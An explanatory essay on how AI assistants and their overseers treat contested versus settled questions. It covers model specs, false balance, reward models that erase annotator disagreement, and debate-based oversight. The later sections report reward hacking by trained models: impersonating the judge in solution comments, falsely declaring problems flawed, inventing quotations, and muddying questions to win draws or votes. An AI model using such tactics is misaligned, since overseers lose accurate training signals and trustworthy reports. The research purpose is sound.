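With ordinary instructions, the model did worst by far on conflicting opinions. It tended to give only one view or strongly favour one of several. Asking it to name the type first doubled its score there and made little difference elsewhere. On questions with a definite answer, its typical mistake was to express doubt or list several answers. Telling the model to be more or less cautious would therefore fix one of these mistakes but make the other worse.

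An assistant that names the right type may still need to ask what would settle the question. The type "Conflicting opinions or research" includes whether people are fundamentally good or evil, whether paracetamol works better than a placebo, and where the hot dog originated. People who have all the evidence could still disagree about human nature. A large enough trial could settle the question about paracetamol for a particular kind of pain, and a historian might one day find an early record of the hot dog. A neutral summary is a reasonable reply to all three questions, but for the last two the assistant should also say which evidence is missing.

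The assistant should also check when a figure was true rather than when the page appeared, because a page published yesterday may repeat a figure from three years ago. One good model reply in the benchmark gives the number of people who had visited the International Space Station as 279 by March 2024 and 258 as of May 2022. A user who had insisted on 258 could see that their figure was once correct.

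### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also tell their models which questions to treat as open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public description of how its models should behave, separates three kinds of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. If the subject is anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's taste. If the user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural views involved without taking a stance. However, it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

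In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A section called "Be honest and transparent" replaced "Seek the truth together", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty here includes the model being truthful about what it is uncertain about.

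Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This appears to give it more freedom than the 2025 version, under which a model pressed to pick a side in a debate could pretend to flip a coin. An earlier update, dated to August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user who asks why antibiotics cure colds wrongly assumes that they do.

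The new version also covers users whose wishes conflict. In an example from 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. Ordering the cake without comment would ignore the earlier request, but refusing would take it too far. The recommended reply is to ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Only the user knows the answer, so the model treats its uncertainty as missing knowledge and doesn't argue about whether they should eat sugar.

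Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the reasoning that the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, and may raise such points. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. In the case of the woman with two job offers, the assistant can mention a drawback she may have overlooked, but can't assume that she would choose the higher salary after more thought.

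Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. But the two companies have similar guidance on contested questions. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinion on heated issues where informed people disagree, whether because their values differ or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

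Both documents distinguish settled questions from open ones more clearly than they distinguish the kinds of open question. An assistant should show restraint whether a question is open because values differ or because the evidence is ambiguous, but in the second case it should also tell the user what would resolve the ambiguity. The examples in the 2025 Model Spec, such as the shape of the Earth and the ethics of euthanasia, are also easy to classify as settled or open. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

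### False balance, and when neutrality is owed

False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. A model did this on a small scale when Cattan and colleagues asked it about *Prison Break*. It combined the right date with a wrong one as if both were true, writing that the season premiered on April 4, 2017, and was "released" on May 30. On whether vaccines cause autism, the same error could leave a parent thinking that scientists are divided.

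OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the model to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes. Where there are several serious views, it should give each attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when a popular folk remedy doesn't work. On a question of fact, the weight given to the remedy should depend on the evidence, although the model may need to explain why so many people believe in it.

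A model that took sides on everything would avoid false balance, but it would steer people towards its own conclusions. OpenAI argues that an assistant shouldn't do this because forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. A widely used assistant could also push millions of people towards the same view, whereas if a friend tells you what she thinks about euthanasia, you can ask another friend. If informed people can defend either side, the assistant has no fact that would justify the push.

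OpenAI concedes that a drawback of neutrality is that the model may stay neutral about things some users consider deeply wrong. The company makes exceptions for genocide and slavery, so it also has to decide which moral questions are settled. That decision is itself a moral judgement, but it is hard to avoid, because an assistant with no exceptions would have to give a balanced account of slavery.

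Users can also ask for one side. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the 2025 version says the model should argue for taxes. This isn't bias, because the user knows what they asked for. The same document also lets companies that build products on the model tell it to take a side, such as opposing affirmative action. This is harder to defend because, as OpenAI notes, the user may not know. The user could then mistake the assistant's persistence for an informed opinion when it is arguing an assigned side. OpenAI says outside companies must not be able to introduce such biases in ChatGPT itself.

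An assistant can stay neutral about values while still assessing the facts people cite. The 2025 Model Spec gives a sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The reply says that supporters expect revenue for public services, that opponents fear lower investment and capital flight, and that the decision involves balancing these goals with fairness. But how much investment falls after a tax rise is a factual question, and economists have estimated the answer. A better reply would give the range of those estimates and explain why they differ. It could then add that people who accept the same estimate may still disagree about how much growth they would give up for a more equal society.

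## Choosing a verdict and the cost of the wrong one

An assistant can give a user the range of economists' estimates and leave the choice about taxes to them. An overseer who is training a model can't always stop there, because the verdict becomes part of what the model learns. Four verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When it fits | What the overseer should write down |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for a side | The evidence supports one answer | The evidence that decided it |
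| Seek more evidence | A fact would settle the dispute, and someone could find it | Which fact, and where to look |
| Record a defensible difference | The parties share the evidence but weigh it differently | Both positions, what divides them and what would reopen the question |
| Refer to people | The choice belongs to someone else, or a mistake would do serious harm | What the parties agree on and what remains to decide |

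Suppose Ana recommends surgery for a patient and Ben recommends drugs. If a scan shows that the tumour is too large to remove, the overseer rules in Ben's favour. If nobody has scanned the patient recently, the overseer asks for a scan. If Ana and Ben have both seen the scan and disagree only about how much risk of death is acceptable, the overseer records the disagreement and leaves the choice to the patient.

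The right verdict also depends on how much judgement the rules allow. A speed limit of 50 fixes the answer, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed leaves it to judgement. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) examines how human judges and GPT-4o decided which state's law governs a lawsuit. Few errors occurred under Wyoming's rule, and a disproportionate share occurred under standards. Some look like ordinary mistakes. In the South Dakota version, 56 percent of the judges who wrongly chose Kansas law argued that the parties did not share a home state, although they did. Other judges may have chosen the law that avoided a limit on compensation, which could be a principled judgement, according to the paper. An overseer who marks every departure from the answer key as an error would treat both groups alike.

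Referring cases to people is useful only if the system refers the right cases. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) tests a system that can uphold a decision, send it back or hold the case for human review. The system got two cases wrong but held both for review, while two comparison systems made five and six errors and flagged none. A system that held every case would also flag every error, so an overseer also needs to know how many correct decisions the tested system held.

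### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose there is some chance, p, that a fact would settle Ana and Ben's dispute, perhaps in an old scan that nobody has looked up. The costs in this example are invented. If the overseer leaves the question open when the scan would have settled it, the patient may get the wrong treatment, at a cost of 10. If the overseer rules for one doctor when both views are defensible, the patient loses a choice that should have been theirs, at a cost of 4. Assume for now that when there is a right answer, the overseer's ruling finds it. The average costs are:

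leaving it open: 10 × p

ruling: 4 × (1 − p)

Leaving the question open is better only if 10p < 4(1 − p), that is, if p is below 4/14, or about 0.29.

| p | Cost of leaving it open | Cost of ruling | Most that a perfect lookup is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At p = 0.3, ruling is slightly better than leaving the question open. A perfect lookup would reveal whether the scan settles the dispute and for whom, which would prevent either error. The overseer should therefore treat such a lookup as worth up to 2.8 before choosing a verdict. A lookup is worth most when the overseer is close to undecided between the two verdicts.

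Real searches can fail, so suppose this one finds the decisive scan 70 percent of the time if it exists. If the search finds nothing, p falls from 0.3 to about 0.11, and the overseer should then leave the question open. The average cost with the search is 0.9, so the search is worth up to 1.9. A search that finds nothing is some evidence that the disagreement is reasonable, and the evidence is stronger the more thorough the search was.

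The overseer may also rule for the wrong doctor. If that happens in 20 percent of the cases that have a right answer, and each such error also costs 10, ruling at p = 0.3 costs 3.4 on average. Leaving the question open is then better, and the threshold for ruling rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

The costs vary with the subject. If an assistant will repeat a verdict on euthanasia to millions of people, wrongly declaring a winner may be much worse than leaving the question open. If the two original costs are swapped, the overseer should leave the question open whenever p is below about 0.71.

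Experimenters can deduct points from a judge's score for using more evidence. Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 for each round of debate, so a judge did best by stopping when another round was unlikely to improve the verdict enough to offset the deduction.

### When training treats taste as error

In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model trained on those comparisons usually rates replies in their place. If people disagreed about a pair for good reasons and the reward model is trained as if the minority were mistaken, the assistant will learn the majority's taste.

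*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this could happen in two sets of comparisons, MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of replies, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. Three to five people judged each pair. They disagreed about which reply was better on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

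The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, in four classes: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
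| Length | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one reply takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pots is a numbered list in one reply and has headings in the other | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ in technical depth | 10% | 10% |
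| Refusal for safety | Only one reply lists ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Only one reply attempts a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Only one reply helps design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two replies object differently to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A reply recommends the wrong algorithm for a maths problem | 14% | 24% |

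Something other than error influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these to individual preferences, but some look more like missing knowledge, so the 75 percent isn't an estimate of how many disagreements are reasonable. The user who mentioned the database server presumably wanted either a description or a performance, and the annotators couldn't ask which. The best explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on how much physics the user knows. Disagreements about length or the bean recipes are closer to pure taste.

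The researchers then tested whether reward models notice such disagreements. A common design, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a score r and predicts the chance that a person will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If three people in five prefer A, the chance should be 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the scores. If everyone prefers A, the gap should be much larger. But developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote both become "A is better".

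Reward models scored two replies almost as far apart when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. For one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 when people agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. Training on all the individual ratings instead of the combined ones did not solve the problem.

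A single score per reply can't fully describe a disagreement anyway. A gap of zero could mean that everyone finds the replies equally good, or that half the people love A and the other half love B. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a spread of ratings for each reply. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and a low value of this expression marks a pair as divided:

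|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

Here λ sets how much the spread counts. Suppose λ is 1 and two replies have means of 3.5 and 3.2. The expression equals −0.1 if both spreads are 0.2 and −2.1 if both are 1.2. The means are the same in both cases, but larger spreads indicate that people are likely to disagree.

Modelling the spread improved AUROC, the chance of ranking a divided pair above an agreed one, by 0.16. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and the researchers' own models scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The version with means and standard deviations also predicted which reply people preferred as well as ordinary models did. But even the best model ranked an agreed pair above a divided one about a third of the time, and the size of a spread doesn't indicate its cause.

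AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner in 73.8 percent of pairs where people disagreed about which reply was better and 73.1 percent of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3 and 64.6 percent. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred compliance in 68 percent of cases and refusal in 18 percent.

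The judge also marked down models that asked for missing knowledge. On unclear requests, replies that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user what they meant scored 6.94. In six cases from another benchmark, WildBench, one model asked for clarification while others answered directly, and the model that asked lost five times. Training an assistant on rewards from judges like this one would discourage it from asking a question that could settle the matter.

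Zhang and colleagues measured scores and verdicts but did not train an assistant with the reward models, so the conclusion that it would learn one taste is an inference from how RLHF works. The inference is strong because training would do little to keep an assistant writing short answers if its reward model scores long ones as though everybody preferred them.

### When confusion pays

If judges call a question open when a fact would settle it, they can reward a debater for hiding the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and a draw pays 0.5. Alice is defending a false answer and would win one plain debate in five, so she expects to earn 0.2. By raising side issues and disputing definitions, she can get the judge to declare a draw 60 percent of the time. If her chances are unchanged in the remaining debates, she now expects:

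0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38

Alice has nearly doubled her reward without making her answer more plausible. Bob, who is right, now expects a reward of 0.62 instead of 0.80. Over many debates, training would push Alice to make questions less clear when she would otherwise lose.

Lowering the reward for a draw would help, but it would also discourage honest admissions that a question is open. If a draw earns only 0.1, Alice does better by arguing plainly. But when a question really is open, each debater would rather take an even chance of winning, worth 0.5, than admit that both answers are defensible. Any reward high enough to make honest admissions worthwhile will also tempt debaters to seek a draw when they expect to lose.

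This argument is based on the payoffs, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. Debaters can also confuse a judge when a draw is not a possible verdict, as with the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

The closest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. A model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

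The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. In the single-player version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, Bob wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The same model learned both roles.

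Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when an answer key supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two baselines. The steadier accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because an overseer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

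Both players learned some ways to muddy the problem. In the single-player version, Alice sometimes declared a problem flawed, one of several tactics that earned high rewards for wrong answers. Bob learned to quibble over wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This rarely won him a majority of the votes, but it occasionally won some, and that partial reward made the tactic worth trying even when the judge couldn't declare a draw.

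Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, and tried critics that did not learn. Both variants did about as well as the single-player version or worse. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice, but gave too little detail to show whether draws had encouraged muddying. Every problem also had a correct answer, so a draw could never have been the right verdict.

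Instructions didn't stop Bob from disputing correct solutions. One version of his prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm Alice's answer when it was right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding lowered his reward. Telling debaters to admit when both answers are defensible would probably fail too, unless they were also rewarded for admitting it.

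When Bob could write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have stopped him from explaining subtle errors. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable.

In a post about the results, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a zealous defence attorney who argues the case whether or not it is true. They accept that Bob may lie, because users will only see Alice's first answer.

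They hope to extend debate to "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging the quality of writing, where no program can check the answer, but the maths experiments can't show whether that will work. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from a persuasive or flattering argument. On a question of values, Bob might also learn to present a defensible choice as an error, because his reward depends on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

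### Errors that a debater can aim at

A judge's random mistakes add noise to training, but a debater can't exploit them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a judge is right about 95 percent of questions but nearly always gets conditional probability wrong. A dishonest debater can steer its debates towards conditional probability, and the judge will then be wrong in far more than 5 percent of them.

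Voudouris (2026), in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, sketched an analysis of this weakness. A later paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata calls the tactic judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. People's judgements may contain such errors even when nobody is trying to exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of people who can't tell from reading a program whether it will run, and so might consistently reward tidy code that fails.

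Judges could mix up the two kinds of disagreement systematically. If a judge tends to call complicated questions open, a debater can make a simple question look complicated. A debater facing a judge who always picks a winner can exploit whatever features of an argument sway that judge. Liu and colleagues tested four such features: an early claim that anchors the judge, extra length, jargon and logical fallacies. Each had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 percentage points, but only the combined effect was statistically significant.

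An advocate's skill also influences AI judges in legal cases. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports that stronger advocate models won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average, across 20 systems. When informed lawyers could decide a case either way, an AI judge's verdict may mostly reflect who argued better.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors' mistakes are fairly independent, but if jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges, and the larger panels were no more accurate. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong verdict during discussion 16.5 percent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the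 figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so discussion favoured the right verdict.

Adding judges barely improved accuracy in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). A small model was right 46.3 percent of the time alone and 48.2 percent when five of its votes were combined. Mixing models from different families did not by itself make their errors independent when they shared a prompt. People did better in Carro and colleagues' study, where the accuracy of their confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8 percent before a debate to 65.3 percent after it.

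Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate some of the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her and may tamper with some of the judge's answers. If he still can't refute her, her case doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular question. As in prover–estimator debate, this would favour arguments with several independent supports over long chains in which every step is essential.

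No protocol removes the need to study the judges. But people can check only a limited amount. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the pace, scale and opacity of modern AI systems make them very hard to supervise.

### Should training allow a verdict of reasonable disagreement?

If judges can't return a verdict of reasonable disagreement, they have to name a winner even when neither side deserves to win. The model then learns the judge's taste, or learns that every question has a winner, and may give users confident answers to contested questions about euthanasia or surgery. A debater who correctly says that informed people could defend either answer also can't be rewarded for it.

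The main argument against letting judges declare a question open is that debaters will learn to seek that verdict when they are losing. Judges may also overuse it, since it takes less work than following a difficult argument. The verdict is hard to check without an answer key, so Carro and colleagues doubt that debates on subjective questions would give a better signal for training models to be honest.

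One compromise is to make "both views are defensible" an answer that a debater has to defend, much as Irving and colleagues let Alice argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. In the dispute about surgery, Alice would have to name the values that divide the doctors. Bob would win by producing a scan that settles the matter or finding an error in one doctor's reasoning. Confusion alone should then not be enough for Alice to win, and Bob would have a reason to look for the missing fact. But Alice would still win if neither Bob nor the judge could find that fact.

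An overseer could instead have people with no stake in the result set aside the open questions before any debate begins, so that debaters could not influence the sorting. The assistant would learn from examples that explain both positions on those questions. The sorting has to come first because, if the overseer discarded questions only after a judge had called them open, a losing debater would still benefit from that verdict, since getting no reward is better than losing. Models like those of Zhang and colleagues could help people find questions to examine, but they are too inaccurate to be used for the final decision.

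If draws remain part of the debate, the overseer can audit some of them and penalise a debater who argued for a draw when a fact would have settled the question. In the invented example, Alice would earn 0.2 by arguing plainly and 0.5 from a draw, so the average penalty must exceed 0.3 to deter her even when a draw is certain. If the overseer audits one draw in ten and always finds the fact when there is one, the penalty for a false draw must exceed 3, which is three times the reward for a win. A debater who overlooked the fact would be penalised too, so the overseer should reserve the penalty for facts that the debater had seen.

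Sorting the questions first seems the safest choice for now, because it doesn't depend on finding the right reward for a draw. Outside training, there is much less reason to withhold that verdict. If a doctor asks two models for advice and neither will be trained on the result, neither gains by making the question less clear, and the doctor needs to know whether the choice depends on what the patient values.
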